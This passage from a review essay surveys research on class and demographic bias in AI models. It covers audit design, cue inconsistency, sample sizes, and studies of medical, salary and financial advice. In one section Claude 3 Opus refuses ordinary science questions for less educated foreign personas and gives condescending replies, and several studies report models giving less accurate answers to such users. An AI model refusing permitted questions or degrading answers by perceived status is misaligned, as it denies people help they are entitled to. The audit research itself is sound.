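| Lexical quality | Variety of words, sentence structure, length | Jo gets a longer answer with more complex sentences |
| Stance and framing | Hedges, boosters, positive or negative tone | Robin gets more "you might want to consider" |
| Content coverage | How much of the relevant material the answer includes | Only Jo gets a comparison of warranties |
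| Factual consistency | Whether the stated facts stay the same | Robin and Jo get different battery lives for the same laptop |
| Scalar outcomes | Recommended amounts | Robin gets a $300 laptop and Jo a $1,500 one |

Amounts are the easiest to compare. To compare content coverage, researchers often have another language model grade the answers, which introduces error. Abeliuk and colleagues found that their graders' scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. Random grading errors make real differences harder to detect. A grader whose scores are affected by signs of class in an answer could also create false differences.

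The principles of control and realism conflict. People of different classes tend to ask for different things in different words, so two users who send identical requests are somewhat artificial. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge this and ask researchers to state whether they have favoured control or realism.

### When a sign of status is also relevant

The hardest problem for a class audit is a cue that signals status but is also relevant to the request, such as the job title "vice-president of strategy." If a vice-president asks how to negotiate a raise and gets bolder advice than a receptionist, the advice may reflect deference to her status or a sensible inference that people in senior roles have more room to negotiate. Comparing the two answers can't show which, because the difference would be the same in either case.

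Survey researchers have a precise account of this problem. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, consider studies that ask whether people would support attacking a country, and describe the country as "a democracy" to some respondents and "not a democracy" to others. The label also changes where respondents think the country is. The comparison isolates the effect of democracy only if

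*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0),

where *Z* is the version a respondent reads and *B* is what the respondent believes about the background. Anyone who reasons by Bayes' rule will violate this condition whenever the attribute goes together with others in the real world. Language models have learned many such associations from text, so they probably violate it too.

Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests to find violations. These tests ask respondents about background beliefs that the label should not have changed. An auditor can do the same by prompting the model, in a separate conversation, for the user's likely field of work or location. The user's budget would be a poor choice for this test because spending power follows from wealth, so a change in the model's estimate of the budget is part of the effect that a class audit measures.

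Telling respondents to think about the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details worked only for those details and others closely tied to them. In the laptop example, an auditor would give both users the same course, software and budget. But the model then no longer has to infer these details, and those inferences may cause the difference in real use.

Dafoe and colleagues had more success with scenarios in which chance decides who has the attribute. A class audit might compare a user who won the lottery with one whose ticket was off by one digit. This would balance most assumptions about the two users' backgrounds, though a lottery winner might get advice about sudden wealth that would not apply to Jo.

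Auditors can also choose requests for which the cue should not matter. For example, whether a rash needs a doctor doesn't depend on whether the patient is a vice-president or a receptionist. Shopping requests don't meet this condition, because wealth directly affects what someone can sensibly buy.

### Whether different cues give the same result

Most audits use one kind of cue and assume it represents the whole group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for race and gender with 14.8 million prompts. The researchers asked three models, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, whether a symptom needed a doctor, what salary to request and whether someone's treatment was legal. The correct answers did not depend on race or gender. The researchers signalled the user's group with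 a first name, an earlier conversation with a real person from that group, an explicit label such as "User is a Black male" or, for race only, dialect.

For every prompt, the researchers subtracted the answer without any cue from the answer with one, then compared the resulting lists of changes. The correlation was about 0.66 when two different kinds of cue signalled the same group and about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled two different groups, so the pattern of changes depended much more on the cue than on the group. The lists for names and explicit labels correlated fairly well, at about 0.84, while the list for African American dialect correlated with those for the other cues at only about 0.49.

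A correlation of 0.98 doesn't mean the two groups received equal answers. If a model recommended $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between the groups would be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes for each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least one pair of cues gave significantly opposite results about which race the model favoured. The same happened for gender in eight of the nine. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

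One reason is that models rarely recognise some cues as signs of a group. When asked to name the user's race, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.3% of the Black users with explicit labels, but fewer than 2% of those whose only cue was an earlier conversation. Cues also change the text in other ways, such as making it longer or simpler. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its answers than in any other model's. It could have been reacting to the form of the sentences without inferring anything about the person.

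Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for gender, race and age in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They collected 10.5 million responses from seven models to questions about topics such as health, salaries, benefits and personal disputes. They conveyed the same attributes through six cues. Four were a name or an explicit statement, each placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were past conversations, written by either a real person or a language model.

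Weeber and colleagues found that answers under different cues correlated at between 0.91 and 0.96. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.66 from Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated the changes that the cues caused rather than the answers themselves. An assistant will tell a software engineer to ask for more pay than a cashier whatever the cue, and such differences between questions raise the correlation between answers even if the cues' effects disagree.

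The cues led to very different conclusions about bias. Weeber and colleagues looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the system prompt produced a difference in only 1 of them, a real person's past conversation in 9, and an explicit statement in the user's message in 20. They suggest that models treat such a statement as a hint that the user wants a tailored answer. An audit of class bias whose personas say "I'm from a low-income family" may therefore largely measure how models respond to that apparent request.

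Neither study varied class. Weeber and colleagues list socioeconomic status among the influences they did not control, and Tonneau and colleagues note that names convey it along with race. How much results depend on the choice of class cue is therefore unknown. The choice may matter more than it does for race, because income, education and occupation are only loosely related and different cues indicate different ones. But an overdraft is much better evidence of what someone can spend than a first name is of what salary to request, so class may cause larger differences in answers, which a change of cue would be less likely to reverse.

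Until someone tests whether results for one cue hold for others, a gap found with surnames is evidence only about surnames. Researchers can't use the Chilean name experiment by Abeliuk and colleagues, for example, to predict how a model will respond to an inbox full of overdraft warnings. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking, before the audit, what a model infers from each cue and what else the cue changes in the text. They also recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the results for each one separately.

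### How many answers an audit needs

Prices vary a lot from answer to answer, and a small audit can easily miss a real gap. The number of answers needed in each group is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*² / *δ*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the prices and *δ* is the gap that researchers want to be able to detect. The value *z*₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. The value *z*₂ = 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With a standard deviation of $150 and a gap of $20,

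*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 150² / 20² = 2 × 7.84 × 56.25 = 882.

An audit would need about 882 answers for wealthy users and 882 for poor ones to reliably detect a $20 gap between the groups. Detecting a $10 gap would take four times as many. With only 50 answers per group, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of $84 or more, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be little evidence against smaller gaps.

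Pairing the answers helps because much of the variation in price comes from differences between requests. If the prices for the two users correlate at 0.8 across requests, 177 pairs are enough. The requests still have to differ, because asking about the same laptop 882 times measures the gap for that laptop precisely but reveals almost nothing about phones or flights.

Audits that measure many things are likely to find some differences by chance. A study of 9 domains, 3 models and 6 measures runs 9 × 3 × 6 = 162 tests. Even if class had no effect, researchers should still expect 162 × 0.05 = 8.1 significant results at the 0.05 level. About half would favour wealthy users and half poor ones, which a reader could mistake for evidence that models treat class differently from subject to subject. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting no false positives would be about 1 in 4,000.

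The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 162, or about 0.0003. Detecting the $20 gap at that level takes about 2,230 answers per group. Researchers need fewer answers if they choose a few measures in advance, as Abeliuk and colleagues advise. Their own experiment covered nine domains and three models. They did not correct jointly across domains, models and measures, so they call the patterns they found across domains descriptive.

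In audits with millions of answers, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Weeber and colleagues' counts of significant results show where groups differed, but readers need the size of each difference to judge whether it matters.

### Frequency, harm and longer conversations

An audit measures how a cue changes an assistant's answers, but the effect on a whole class also depends on how often its members give that cue. In the survey by Bassignana and colleagues, greetings were about two percentage points more common in lower-class prompts than in upper-class ones. If a greeting lowered the recommended price by $100, the average price would differ by only about $2 between the classes. A rarer cue could matter more if almost everyone who gives it is poor.

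A gap in the answers also doesn't establish that anyone was worse off. Bertrand and Mullainathan could count callbacks but not jobs or wages, and an audit of an assistant provides even less evidence about outcomes because its users are invented. Robin might be glad of the $300 laptop, or might find in a month that it can't run the software for the course. Researchers would have to follow real people who had acted on the advice to find out.

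Most audits also stop after one answer. If Robin then asked for something faster, the gap might close. Or the assistant could save a note that Robin prefers cheap products and apply it to every later request. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that effects may build up or reverse over a conversation, which a single-message test cannot detect. Researchers can use real conversation histories, but those users differ in what they talked about as well as in class.

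## Experiments on answer quality, refusals and medical caution

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) used science exam questions to test whether models serve less educated people worse. These questions have one right answer regardless of who asks, so if a model answers correctly for one user and wrongly for another, the second user has received a worse answer. Differences in advice about jobs or health are harder to judge, because a different answer may suit a different user.

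### Exam questions with a biography attached

Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed a short biography of the user before each question. In these biographies, Sharon Williams was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and Anika Patel was an astrophysicist from Mumbai who wrote imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei came from a Russian village, had little education and wrote broken English.

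The questions came from two existing tests, SciQ (1,000 science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that target common misconceptions). The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, which were current in early 2024 and are now several generations old. The researchers told them to reply with one of the listed answers and nothing else, then marked each reply as correct, incorrect or refused. They also asked every question without a biography, as a baseline.

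On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for the less educated users than they did without a biography. On SciQ, only Claude's losses were clear. GPT-4's losses were too small to be significant, and Llama's were significant only for Alexei, and only at the 10% level.

Jimmy and Sharon differ in dialect, work and hobbies as well as schooling. The researchers therefore wrote two closer pairs, one American and one Iranian, in which only the level of education changed. Within each pair, the hobbies were identical and the language was very similar. The table shows the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly, with refusals counted as incorrect.

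| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

In Claude, less schooling lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for the American user and by 25.5 points for the Iranian user. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came from the combination of low education and foreign origin. GPT-4 performed about equally well for all four users.

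Llama's accuracy fell by more than 11 points whichever biography it was given, and the educated American got worse answers than the less educated one. Including any biography at all seems to have made this small model less accurate. Comparing a less educated user with the no-biography baseline, as the main experiment did, can therefore overstate the effect of schooling. Comparing two users who both have biographies is safer.

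### Refusals and mockery

Claude refused 10.9% of questions when the user was foreign and less educated, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused 3.0% for less educated Americans, so low education alone did not raise refusals. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused fewer than 2% of questions for every type of user.

Some of these refusals look like suspicion of the user. Without a user biography, Claude answered "nuclear" when asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. It told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives, and offered to talk about fishing or folk music. It also declined to say when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with the user's stated interests. Other subjects it avoided with less educated users from Iran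 or Russia included drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks.

In other refusals, Claude wrote that the question was too technical for someone with the user's background and that it didn't want to mislead them by guessing. But it gave other users the correct answer, which suggests it would not have been guessing.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues reviewed the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking. The share was below 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. One reply opened with a stage direction describing the speaker as using "simple, broken English".

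The wording of these replies suggests that Claude was playing the character in the biography more than showing contempt for the user. Asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In another reply, it described its own schooling as mostly "readin', writin' and 'rithmetic". Some of its mistakes may therefore be imitations of what Alexei would say. The user still gets a bad answer, but Claude would be less likely to play the character in a product that clearly labels stored facts as information about the user, so the experiment may exaggerate how often this would happen in practice.

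Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they did not test. Developers train models on human ratings of answers, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. The researchers also acknowledge that a language model wrote most of the biographies used in the study, that these are probably caricatures, and that people rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a question.

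Newer models refuse much less often, at least on medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often models explicitly refused open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them overall and 2% of those in Zulu, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The questions carried no signs of class, so these figures can't show whether the few remaining refusals go mostly to poorer users.

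Differences in answer quality have lasted longer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 variants of real English requests for writing help, reworded at different levels of fluency. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but they did echo the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. Matching a user's style is a poor way to help with a cover letter, since the user presumably wants the letter to read better than the request, though it can be polite in conversation.

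### Rich and poor profiles in memory

Few people describe themselves before each question, but an assistant with a memory may supply those details for them. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models by putting a user profile into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, and asking questions about other people's emotions.

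The researchers produced a privileged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 basic profiles, changing the user's demographics, family background, social connections and assets. In one pair, the privileged user holds an endowed chair in history at an Ivy League university and collects antique maps, while the disadvantaged user teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay library fees.

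The questions came from a psychological test with 42 short scenarios. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model must choose which of five emotions he most likely feels. The test's correct answer is joy. The question is about Kevin, so the user's wealth should make no difference. To check this, Fang and colleagues asked annotators whether people from contrasting backgrounds would answer each scenario differently, and dropped the nine scenarios for which at least 20% of judgements were yes. They scored the model's answers to the remaining scenarios as right or wrong.

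Seven models showed a significant accuracy gap between the two kinds of profile. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points. A positive gap means the model was more accurate for privileged users.

| Model | Privileged | Disadvantaged | Gap | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.96 | 70.81 | 5.15 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.62 | 76.57 | 5.05 | 84.85 |
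| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.10 | 77.37 | 2.73 | 90.91 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 64.91 | 62.24 | 2.67 | 84.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.42 | 62.31 | 2.11 | 78.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.33 | 82.03 | 1.30 | 84.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.69 | 65.56 | −6.87 | 63.64 |

Seven of the fifteen models showed a significant gap in accuracy between privileged and disadvantaged users. Six were more accurate for privileged users, and Qwen2.5 was more accurate for disadvantaged ones. The other eight models, which included Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no significant gap.

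The test has 33 scenarios, so each is worth 3 points, and even the largest gap in favour of privileged users amounts to fewer than two scenarios. Adding any user profile often changed scores more than whether the user was privileged or disadvantaged. Compared with no profile, Llama 3.2's score fell 20 points when the user was privileged and less than 3 points further when the user was disadvantaged.

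Which models show a gap also depends somewhat on the choice of questions. Fang and colleagues give a second set of results, which seem to cover the full 42 scenarios. In this set, Llama 3.1 no longer has a significant gap, while Ministral 8B, which had none in the main results, scores 7.9 points lower for disadvantaged users. Both Claude Sonnet models, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 show gaps in both sets.

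It is less clear that wealth caused these gaps. The privileged historian is a white man and the disadvantaged one is a Black woman, so the profiles can mix class with race and gender. The researchers found no significant difference when they varied only income, comparing people on more than $200,000 or less than $15,000 a year with those in between. They also found none when they varied only education, from dropping out of high school to holding a degree. They ran these checks on just three models, two of which had already shown no gap. The third, Llama 4 Maverick, had shown the largest gap in favour of privileged users, so its result suggests that one line about income has less effect than a life story.

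The models' reasoning doesn't establish the cause either. Fang and colleagues classified several models' errors and found that DeepSeek-R1 had drawn on the user's profile in 70.7% of its errors for disadvantaged users and 92.9% of its errors for privileged ones. Irrelevant details evidently contributed to its errors for privileged users too, although it made fewer errors for them.

These are real losses of accuracy, and a user's need for simpler language or cheaper care can't justify misreading Kevin's feelings. But they are errors about a third person, not the user. The study also tested advice to users about their own negative emotions, where their circumstances might properly matter, but those tests varied only age, gender, race and religion.

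### Job advice under Chilean surnames

In the Chilean experiment, Abeliuk and colleagues signalled status through surnames, which reveal much less about a user than a life story does. They paired each of 30 high-status and 29 low-status surnames with a man's and a woman's first name, making 118 invented users. Each message was in Spanish and began with "My name is" and the name, followed by a request for practical advice. The requests covered nine subjects.

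Averaged over all subjects, the effects of status were small and mostly not significant. They were largest and most consistent for employment. Abeliuk and colleagues report the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. In job advice, GPT-4o mini used more positive language for high-status names (*d* = 0.48), and another language model rated those answers as more helpful (*d* = 0.26).

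If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.26 means that a randomly chosen answer to a high-status name scores higher than one to a low-status name about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For positive language, the figure is about 63%. A single user would not notice either difference. The helpfulness result is significant only at the 5% level, and an experiment with this many comparisons should produce several such results by chance.

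The gap in helpfulness appeared only among women. Among men, the main difference was in sentence structure, which was more complex for high-status names (*d* = 0.69).

With low-status names, GPT-4o mini used more hedges and more boosters, and favoured words such as "exceptional" and "overcome it". Abeliuk and colleagues read this as patronising. That is plausible, but job seekers might find the same words encouraging, and the study didn't ask any. Lower helpfulness is clearer evidence of worse answers, because the rating covered whether the advice was specific, complete and actionable, and the model doing the rating couldn't see the names. A surname gives no information about the user's field or experience, so it is little reason to give vaguer advice.

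The other two models did not show the same pattern, so a company that switched from one of these models to another could not rely on its earlier tests. Qwen-2.5 used more positive language with the low-status names (*d* = −0.37). The only effect that Abeliuk and colleagues report for Qwen-3.6, the newest of the three, is that related words were slightly farther apart in sentences written to high-status names.

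### Patients who ask for themselves

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether the way patients write affects a model's advice on whether to see a doctor or stay at home. They used 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions that people had posted on Reddit. They altered the messages in ways that should not matter medically, such as adding typos or extra spaces, removing capital letters, or making the language more dramatic or less certain.

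Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered each message three times. Another model recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. Because models' answers vary between attempts, the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they sent the original message again. For part of the data, they also had clinicians' judgements of what the patient needed. The table shows the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points above that normal variation.

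| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| No capital letters | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The right-hand column counts patients who, according to clinicians, needed more care than managing at home, so a difference in reading level can't justify these answers. But overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed, which implies that the alterations also corrected some answers. Gourabathina and colleagues take their results as evidence that the models are brittle, and don't claim that a particular style will always lead to less care.

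The typos and extra spaces were intended to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology. The experiment did not vary income. Poorer patients would be affected more only if they wrote in these styles more often. If messages without capitals were ten percentage points more common among poor patients than among rich ones, an increase of 4.6 points in wrong advice would widen the gap in wrong advice between the two groups by less than half a point.

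In a further test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, most of them from medical exam questions, either directly or after a simulated conversation with the patient. Typos reduced accuracy by about 7 points, writing everything in capitals by 7 to 8, and exclamation marks by 5 to 8. Models that lose this much accuracy over punctuation are unreliable for everyone, so the loss is not good evidence that they made a judgement about who the patient is.

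*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler problem in newer models. The researchers wrote 60 low-risk health questions and rephrased them in English and Chinese, formally and colloquially, with signs of either high or low health literacy. The high-literacy versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while the low-literacy versions asked for the same information in plainer, less organised language. The researchers also varied the format, and gave the resulting 4,320 prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B.

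The models answered nearly every question and added almost no defensive disclaimers. Medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors. But all five models left out more when questions used low-literacy wording, including explanations of causes, the point at which a symptom becomes dangerous, and what to do next.

Because a less knowledgeable patient may need a simpler answer, Xu and colleagues scored the medical content against a checklist for each question and ignored how plain the language was. An answer with no technical terms could still get full marks. The answers to low-literacy questions were simpler, but their content was also slightly worse. On a five-point scale of missing substance, low-literacy wording raised the average by 0.117, about as much as citing a medical authority in an English question. The choice of model mattered far more, with 0.79 points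 between the best and worst models.

Some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. A user who writes with medical terms and clear context tells the model more precisely what to cover, and an answer that covers it scores higher on a checklist. Colloquial language alone had no effect on how much substance the answers left out, which suggests that informality isn't the cause. Both this experiment and the one by Gourabathina and colleagues largely use wording written by researchers or models, unlike tests that put medical questions after real people's earlier conversations.

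Human clinicians do something similar. *Consultations about randomised controlled trials are shorter and less in-depth* describes how health professionals explained clinical trials to patients. Conversations with disadvantaged patients were shorter, although the researchers had expected them to be longer because these patients tend to understand less about trials and so have more to gain from discussion. The patients asked fewer questions, and the professionals gave them fewer chances to ask. Models trained on human text may have learned the same pattern. Patients who know less may well need plainer words, but they also need more explanation than a shortened answer gives.

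### Patients whom someone else describes

The largest medical experiments on income are third-person audits, in which the model is asked about someone other than its user, as when a doctor asks about "a low-income patient".

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, on 500 emergency-department cases written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Physicians reviewed 200 of the cases. Each case had a neutral version and 23 others that added a label, such as high-income, unemployed or unhoused. For each version, the models decided how urgent the case was, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient and whether to order a mental health assessment, giving 432,000 answers in total.

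Across all the models, patients labelled high-income were significantly more likely to be recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans, and those labelled low-income were less likely to be. The effects were modest. The high-income label raised testing recommendations by 7.4% in Qwen-2-72B and by 3.5% in a smaller Qwen model. Only four of the nine models showed any significant differences in testing recommendations between the labelled groups and the neutral version.

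*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the later, published version of Omar and colleagues' study, which used 1,000 cases, each in 32 variations, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models again recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income ones, and the differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons.

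The difference in recommended scans is hard to defend. The symptoms were identical, and although a doctor might order fewer scans for a poor patient because of the cost, the models had to decide which tests the case called for. But the experiment had no agreed correct answer for each case, so it doesn't establish which patients got the worse recommendation. An unnecessary CT scan exposes a patient to radiation and may lead to further pointless procedures. The models may have recommended too many tests for rich patients, too few for poor patients, or both.

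Labels about housing had larger effects. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for unhoused patients than for the neutral version. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave them a 13.6% higher score for hospital admission. The higher admission score may be justified, because someone with nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed that another patient doesn't. The assessments are harder to justify, even though homelessness is associated with higher rates of depression. Two physicians reviewed cases in which at least five models had added an assessment because of a label, and saw no clinical reason for one. One of these patients was a 40-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea.

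Omar and colleagues also questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which a label had led it to recommend an assessment. It explicitly cited the patient's social group in 30 of them, and withdrew its recommendation in 20 of those 30 when challenged. The withdrawals are weak evidence that it recognised a mistake, since models often change their answers when a user objects.

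## Experiments on salary, saving and investment advice

A user's wealth is relevant to money advice more often than to medical advice. Someone with $500 in the bank should not invest like someone with $500,000, whereas patients with identical symptoms need the same scan whatever they earn. Researchers therefore can't count every difference between the advice given to rich and poor users as unfair. Salary advice comes closest to a clean test of unfair treatment, because pay depends on the job, the place and the applicant's experience, and very little on whether the applicant went to boarding school.

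### Salary advice and guessed income

A follow-up to the study of how emojis and price words change a model's estimate of class tested whether that estimate changes the model's advice. The same researcher published both in August 2026. The estimate did change the advice in three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Steering their activations towards high status raised the salaries they recommended by 141%, which would turn a $60,000 recommendation into about $145,000.

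The researcher then tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can't steer these models because their weights are private, so the researcher put the class cues in the conversation. Over several turns, one invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment, but neither stated their class. Both then asked the same salary question. The researcher asked the model to estimate the user's earnings only after that.

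Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. Yet the salaries it had recommended they ask for, about $147,500 and $145,000 respectively, differed by less than 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT declined to estimate an income, though it listed Aspen and boarding school as cues.

The researcher asked Gemini for the incomes after it had recommended salaries, so it may have estimated them only then, rather than inferring who was rich earlier and leaving that out of its recommendations. Its figure of $85,000 is high for someone who struggles to heat an apartment, and the salary it had just recommended may have raised the estimate.

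The difference between the small and larger models is also less clear than it looks from the figures of 141% and 2%. The researcher thinks the larger models learned in later training when not to use such estimates. That may be right, but part of the difference could arise because steering is a much stronger intervention than a remark about Aspen.

The results were similar for names. When the researcher asked for stories about characters known only by name, José's income was about $42,000 and Wei's was about $111,000. When users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, all four got advice that assumed the same income of $4,000 a month.

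From these and similar trials, the researcher concludes that a model's guesses about a user have little effect on salary, career, medical and investment advice, and more effect on suggestions for books, gifts, holidays and parties. The models seem to avoid treating users differently where it would look like discrimination, but not where it could pass as personalisation. For class, only the finding of little effect on advice has much support here, because the examples about books and travel used signs of gender, such as an emoji in a request for a novel, rather than signs of wealth.

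One person ran all of these experiments, wrote them up informally, and doesn't say how many runs the salary figures are based on. A gap of $2,500 could easily be chance. The much larger gap in guessed income is harder to attribute to chance, which makes this a useful demonstration that a frontier model can infer a large difference in class and still give nearly the same advice.

### Wealth assumed from caste, schooling and district

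*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to invented Indians who all make the same request for financial advice. Their descriptions vary in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place, and some omit one or more of these details. Along with its advice, GPT-4o had to state its estimates of the person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after the advice. Most other experiments have to infer a model's estimate of the user from its answers or activations.

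The caste labels follow India's official categories. "General" covers castes outside the official lists of disadvantaged groups, which are the Other Backward Classes, the Scheduled Castes (groups formerly called "untouchable") and the Scheduled Tribes. The table shows the average wealth GPT-4o stated for each category, in thousands of rupees.

| Caste label | Wealth before advice | Wealth after advice |
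|---|---|---|
| General | 155.5 | 208.8 |
| Other Backward Classes | 104.2 | 153.9 |
| Scheduled Castes | 82.1 | 126.9 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 82.5 | 126.3 |
| None given | 185.5 | 241.2 |

GPT-4o assumed that a person from a Scheduled Caste had about half the wealth of an otherwise identical person in the General category. Mahajan adds up wealth, income and savings and reports that, after the advice, the Scheduled Caste total was 114,000 rupees lower than the General total. The advice accounted for 26,500 rupees of this gap, because its projected gain was smaller for the Scheduled Caste person. The other 87,500 rupees, about three quarters, came from what GPT-4o had assumed before giving any advice.

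The harm depends on that split. A user can ignore GPT-4o's assumption of too little wealth if the advice is good, but is worse off if the model projects smaller gains because it recommends less ambitious plans. Mahajan reports such a difference in advice by gender. In another model's comparison of paired answers, men more often got advice on investing and enterprise, and women on cautious saving and basic financial literacy. However, a keyword count showed little difference in topics, and the paper doesn't report a similar comparison of answers by caste.

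Across the personas without a caste label, GPT-4o assumed 63% more wealth for men than for women on average, but the median was 20,000 rupees for both. A minority of very high estimates, many of them for older people, produced the gap in the averages. Estimates also vary widely within each caste. Among General personas, the standard deviation is about three times the mean, so the typical gap between castes may be smaller than the table suggests.

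### What the model assumes when a detail is missing

When caste was left out, GPT-4o in effect treated the user as privileged. It assumed 185,500 rupees, more than for any caste it was told about. The estimates vary widely, so the difference from the General category could be chance, and Mahajan describes the two as generally indistinguishable. The gap between unlabelled users and the three disadvantaged groups is much larger.

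GPT-4o filled in missing schooling the opposite way, treating people with no stated education much like uneducated people. In the same set of answers, it assumed an average wealth of 37,800 rupees for people with no stated education, 29,400 for those described as uneducated and 154,700 for college graduates. It also treated people with no stated job status much like the unemployed, assuming an average monthly income of 610 rupees for them, 300 for the unemployed and 33,740 for the employed. Someone who didn't mention a job could therefore get advice meant for a person with almost no income.

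Place worked as a proxy for wealth. Averaged by state, assumed wealth had a correlation of 0.85 with economic output per person. Naming a district also appeared to shrink the gender gap in total assumed resources, from 60.1% to 2.5%. Mahajan takes this as a sign that GPT-4o relies less on gender when the prompt says where someone lives, but age could explain much of the change. The personas with districts were all the same age and had little assumed wealth, while the others ranged from 18 to 70 and the gaps grew with age.

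GPT-4o's ranking of the groups broadly matches Indian statistics on who has more money, but a caste average is a poor substitute for a bank balance that the user could state in one sentence. The experiment also required GPT-4o to guess in every answer, and it used explicit labels that few people would include in a request for advice. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the near-equal salary advice from Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that current models may not turn such guesses into equally large differences.

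### A lifetime of following the advice

The effects of small differences in saving or investment advice can grow over decades. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, estimated how much by simulating people who follow GPT-5.2's recommendations every year from age 22.

They first asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking for advice on spending and one asking for advice on investing. They kept the messages from 952 people and used the wording of the requests for 1,000 simulated lives.

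One simulated person was 26, earned $68,810 before tax and had $24,380 saved. The program picked messages by a 25-year-old earning about $75,000 who wanted to go out more without reducing their savings, and replaced the age, income and savings with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 suggested investing perhaps 15 to 25% of each paycheck and setting aside a fixed amount for fun. A second model, GPT-5 Mini, converted this advice into $17,845 of saving and $44,378 of spending for the year. The program then applied random changes in pay, employment and market returns, and the person began the next year with new messages.

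The advice would be an improvement for most people. More than 20% of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly everyone who followed the advice in the simulation had passed that amount by age 30. Choukhmane and colleagues stress that this result assumes people follow the advice, and that they did not test whether real people would do so.

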